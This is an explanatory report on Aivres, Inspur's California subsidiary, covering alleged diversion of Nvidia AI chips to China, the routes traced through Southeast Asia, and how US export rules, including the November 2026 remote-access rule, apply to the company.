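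C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that were physically diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.3% of Aivres's known exports to Southeast Asia, and C4ADS attributes none of them to Aivres. Diversion is hard to document, and C4ADS counted only chips that the available documents named explicitly. It thinks its total is almost certainly too low, so the small figure is poor evidence that diversion is rare.

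Neither Inspur nor Aivres replied to Reuters about the Megaspeed documents. In a response published on 1 December 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson said that Nvidia had no plans to sell to Aivres and was still finishing its due diligence on the firm. This was a marked change from six months earlier, when Nvidia had named Aivres among the companies bringing its next generation of systems to market. The unfinished due diligence also seems at odds with Nvidia's assurance to the Journal in 2025 that it evaluates partners before they receive its products, although the spokesperson may have been referring to a new review.

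### The Maginfra route

The Times also traced separate shipments into China, where Maginfra, a company with a state-owned background, imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. More than 1,500 of the servers had prices consistent with advanced AI machines.

Unlike the machines in Jakarta, these servers physically entered China. However, a server's price is not enough to identify its chip, and some expensive servers use chips that do not need the same licence as Blackwell. The import records are therefore evidence of a large hardware trade and a reason to suspect diversion, but they do not by themselves prove that each shipment broke US rules.

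Maginfra has no apparent direct corporate relationship with Inspur. The Times found two circumstantial connections. Maginfra's address is near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors named on Maginfra's patents had worked for Inspur. Each has an innocent explanation, since engineers often change employers without moving to another city. Together they make some relationship more likely, though not necessarily common ownership or control.

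The newspaper's evidence about customers further links the two companies. Chinese universities, including some involved in defence research, had sought or obtained Maginfra and Inspur servers containing advanced chips. In November 2025 Maginfra also signed a $165 million contract to sell high-performance computing technology to a unit of a Chinese state-owned bank. A university's request for a server is weaker evidence than a delivery, but C4ADS separately found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into larger contracts.

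William George, director of research at ImportGenius, said it was hard not to associate the signs with a network backed by Chinese state power and built to evade export controls. His reading is reasonable for Maginfra and Inspur, but it is based on the overall pattern rather than on a document describing such an arrangement.

The evidence does not connect Maginfra's machines to Aivres. Aivres sent large numbers of servers to Malaysia and Maginfra imported large numbers from there, so some could have been the same machines. But Malaysia also receives AI servers from other manufacturers, as the Gigabyte case shows, and no published account traces a machine from Aivres to Maginfra. Serial numbers or a chain of sales contracts could show whether any of the machines were the same. Maginfra did not respond to the Times.

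## Which US export rules apply to Aivres?

As of late November 2026, BIS had not put Aivres on the Entity List, and no US export rule singles the company out. The rules that apply to it depend largely on where it buys and ships its goods. Export rules apply when goods leave the United States or change hands abroad, so Aivres has not needed a licence to buy Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia sells to it in California. Restrictions begin when Aivres ships servers out of the country, but until November 2026 few restrictions applied to Southeast Asia.

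### The listings of 2023 and 2025

BIS added Inspur Group to its Entity List on 2 March 2023 for acquiring and trying to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation. The listing did not cover Inspur Electronic or the California company, which were legally separate. Suppliers were supposed to treat ownership by a listed company as a warning sign and check that the goods would not reach the parent. Nvidia kept supplying the California company.

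In March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added six more Inspur companies to its Entity List. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) says BIS listed them for contributing to Inspur's supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring American goods for Chinese government or military projects. Five are in China: Inspur Software, Inspur Electronic, a separate Beijing company with a name similar to Inspur Electronic's, and two Hong Kong companies. The sixth is Inspur Taiwan.

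The notice does not list Aivres or Inspur Systems as an entry or an alias, though it gives eight other names for Inspur Electronic alone, including IEIT Systems. Some reference pages mistakenly count Aivres among the six.

The terms are about as strict as the list allows. Anyone supplying the six needs a licence for every item subject to US export rules, including ordinary office equipment, and BIS reviews applications under a "policy of denial". Applications to supply two Beijing AI organisations in the same notice face a "presumption of denial", which leaves slightly more room for approval. The requirement also covers some goods made abroad with American technology, so Inspur Electronic cannot avoid it simply by buying from a factory in Taiwan.

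It is unclear how well the listing works. Hunterbrook Media found at least six newer versions of AMD firmware in server updates that Inspur Electronic posted after March 2025, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Firmware Appeared in Updates From China-Listed IEIT, Report Says* (2026). The finding raises the question of how the firmware got there, but it does not implicate Aivres.

### Why a sale in California is not an export

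The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS has long understood an export as sending hardware, software or source code out of the United States, or making software available for download abroad. Under that definition, delivering GPUs to Milpitas from elsewhere in the United States is not an export. The Entity List also covers "in-country" transfers, but the export regulations define these as a change of user or use inside a single foreign country, which excludes a sale within California.

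The place of delivery therefore matters more than the address on the invoice. If Nvidia sent boards from Taiwan straight to an assembler in Malaysia on Aivres's orders, the sale would not be domestic, and the export rules for that shipment would apply.

Even in a domestic sale, nobody may sell goods knowing that the buyer is about to break the export rules with them. "Knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, so not asking gives a supplier little protection. Nvidia would break the law if it sold chips to Aivres knowing that they were going to Inspur Group without a licence. Aivres may not buy chips in its own name and pass them to a listed affiliate.

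When Aivres exports, it has to check whether a listed company is a party to the transaction, which in practice means the purchaser, the end user or an intermediate recipient. Owning the exporter doesn't make a company a party, so Inspur Electronic's shareholding doesn't create a licence requirement for a sale to Indonesia. The export rules also don't stop Aivres from paying dividends to a listed parent.

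US export rules restrict technical information much more than money. If an engineer in Milpitas emails server drawings to Inspur Electronic in Jinan, that is an export to a listed company. Ordinary cooperation between Aivres and Inspur Electronic could therefore be a bigger legal risk than the shareholding, especially if they still shared a server model in January 2026, as the SUSE bulletin suggests. No public evidence shows that Aivres sent its parent anything without a licence.

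Aivres also has to consider the country of destination and, for advanced chips, the headquarters of the recipient's ultimate parent.

### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025, BIS tried to end the need to list each subsidiary by name. Under its Affiliates Rule, a foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies faces the same restrictions as its owners. The rule counts ownership through intermediate companies and adds together the stakes of multiple listed owners.

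The 50% rule applies only to foreign companies, so it does not cover Aivres, which is a California company. Inspur Electronic's full ownership of Aivres would otherwise meet the threshold, because Inspur Electronic is itself on the list. Inspur Group's stake in Inspur Electronic is only a third, which is below the threshold.

| Account of the ownership | At least 50% held by listed companies? | Foreign company? | Would the rule apply? |
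|---|---|---|---|
| Inspur Electronic owns all of Aivres | Yes | No | No |
| Inspur Group holds a majority directly | Yes | No | No |
| Inspur holds only 33% of Aivres | No | No | No |
| China Greatwall controls Aivres | No, unless listed companies hold half | No | No |
| KAYTUS in Singapore, wholly owned by Inspur Electronic, as HPE alleged | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The result depends on the company's nationality, so the argument about Aivres's shareholders doesn't affect it. This limit probably comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises BIS to keep a list of "foreign persons". Automatically extending that list to American companies would therefore be hard to defend. A foreign subsidiary of Aivres would be in the same position as KAYTUS.

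None of this has had much practical effect, because the rule was in force for only about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended some of its controls on rare-earth exports. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason.

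### Buyers with a Chinese parent

A separate rule applies to advanced chips and the servers that contain them. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send them to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the company itself is in Singapore or Malaysia. The same applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There is no list of the companies this rule covers.

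The requirement became uncertain in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme for licensing advanced chips worldwide. Exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not.

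Lawyers interviewed by Liu (2026) in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* called this a clarification rather than a new curb, though Beijing criticised it. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the best American chips may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries abroad for almost a year. These accounts could both be true if the requirement stayed in effect but some exporters believed that nobody was enforcing it. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, BIS let data centres that had received chips without the necessary licence keep using them until further notice.

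The guidance does not affect Nvidia's sales to Aivres in Milpitas, because the licence requirement covers "all destinations outside the United States" (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Tolomia (2026) reports the same limit. Nvidia would, however, need a licence to deliver chips to an Aivres warehouse in Malaysia, because every account that names Aivres's ultimate parent places that parent in China.

Under the rule, Aivres would have needed a licence to sell racks to Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. If Megaspeed had no Chinese parent and the machines stayed where they were, Aivres could have sold it the same racks without a licence, even though Megaspeed could then rent them to Apex.

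### The rule of November 2026

According to Wiley's alert, BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully buy.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 largely ends this. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduces two licence requirements that matter for Aivres.

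One rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go into any data centre outside the United States that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 units. The threshold is therefore about 300 such chips, or slightly more than four racks.

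The other requirement depends on the destination country. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. An exception covers recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter files reports. The exception depends on who receives the chips, so Aivres's own address in California doesn't qualify its exports.

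If Aivres sold Indosat the same 32 racks today, it would need a licence on the basis of the country alone, because Indosat is an Indonesian company without an American parent. The 2,304 chips also come to about 92 million units, nearly eight times the threshold. If INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up, were to use most of the chips, and Aivres had found that customer before the sale, as the Wall Street Journal's sources said, Aivres would know enough to need a licence for the use as well. Assembling the racks abroad would not avoid the requirement, because the rule also covers foreign-made machines that contain the chips.

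Small details can determine whether the rules on use apply. Renting four racks to Chinese customers would keep a data centre just below the threshold, at 11.5 million units, although BIS adds up the capacity of sites that operate as one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees next, are exempt. This could matter to ByteDance, which might run both recommendation software and language models on the same kind of chip. Even if the rules on use did not apply, Aivres would still need the country licence to ship to Indonesia or Malaysia.

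If Aivres opened its own data centre in Malaysia, it would seem to meet the wording of the exception for American recipients, because its headquarters are in Milpitas. But it would still need a licence under the 2023 requirement, because its ultimate parent is Chinese.

Data centres already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". If INF Tech still uses the Jakarta racks on that scale, the deadline applies to Indosat. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, but Morrison Foerster say some of its statements about whether earlier deployments were legal are contestable. BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014 favour the data centres on this point.

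In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step". The rule does not change the treatment of sales inside the United States.

### The federal inquiry

Little is public about the inquiry into Aivres that Liberty Times reported in September 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the government had not accused the company of anything by 25 November. The OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions "federal investigations", but it draws on press coverage and gives no agency, date or suspected offence.

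Megaspeed's case is much further along. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations, and US authorities say that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Speedmatrix ordered GB300 modules from Aivres the following month. Nvidia's decision did not legally bind Aivres, but investigators would presumably want to know whether Aivres knew about it and why the order came when it did.

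The US blacklisted Megaspeed, Aivres's largest known customer, in November 2026, which limits what Aivres can sell to it. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the listing does not automatically cover Speedmatrix, the Megaspeed subsidiary that imported the machines. The new country licence for Malaysia closes most of that gap for advanced chips.

The toughest known step against Aivres so far is Nvidia's statement that it does not plan to sell to the company.

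### Should the government go further?

The argument for acting against Aivres is that the company defeats much of the purpose of the earlier listings. BIS refuses licences to Inspur Electronic because of its work on military supercomputers, yet a company that Inspur Electronic reportedly owns has bought billions of dollars' worth of the same class of technology in California. Even if no chip reached the parent, Aivres could supply it with profits, customers and experience of building the newest machines. The Eastmoney columnist quoted by Asia Times said that Aivres had helped give Inspur time to move from Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones. He was writing to reassure shareholders, so the remark is more telling than if an American critic had made it.

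Adding Aivres to the Entity List may not be the right method, however. The statute's reference to foreign persons is an obstacle, and a listing would not by itself prohibit a delivery within California. BIS can also issue a denial order, which can take export privileges away from an American company and would be a suitable measure against a business that depends on exports. A denial order normally requires evidence of a violation, or of one about to happen. The public record contains strong evidence of remote access but little of illegal diversion by Aivres.

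Broader ownership rules also have drawbacks. Exporters would have to trace the shareholders of every customer, which can be hard, as the conflicting accounts of Aivres's ownership show. That burden is manageable, since the US Treasury has long applied a 50% ownership test in its financial sanctions. But a 50% threshold gives owners a reason to reduce their stake to 49%, and China has shown that it will bargain over such rules. A test that excludes American subsidiaries would not affect Aivres's purchases within the US.

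Two bills in Congress address other parts of the problem, though neither appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by a wide margin in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power over the remote use of controlled hardware. This would strengthen the legal basis for the November rule, since BIS had earlier taken the position that cloud access was not an export. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location before export. Location checks could help investigators find a server that had moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but they would not detect a company in Shanghai remotely using racks that stayed in Jakarta.
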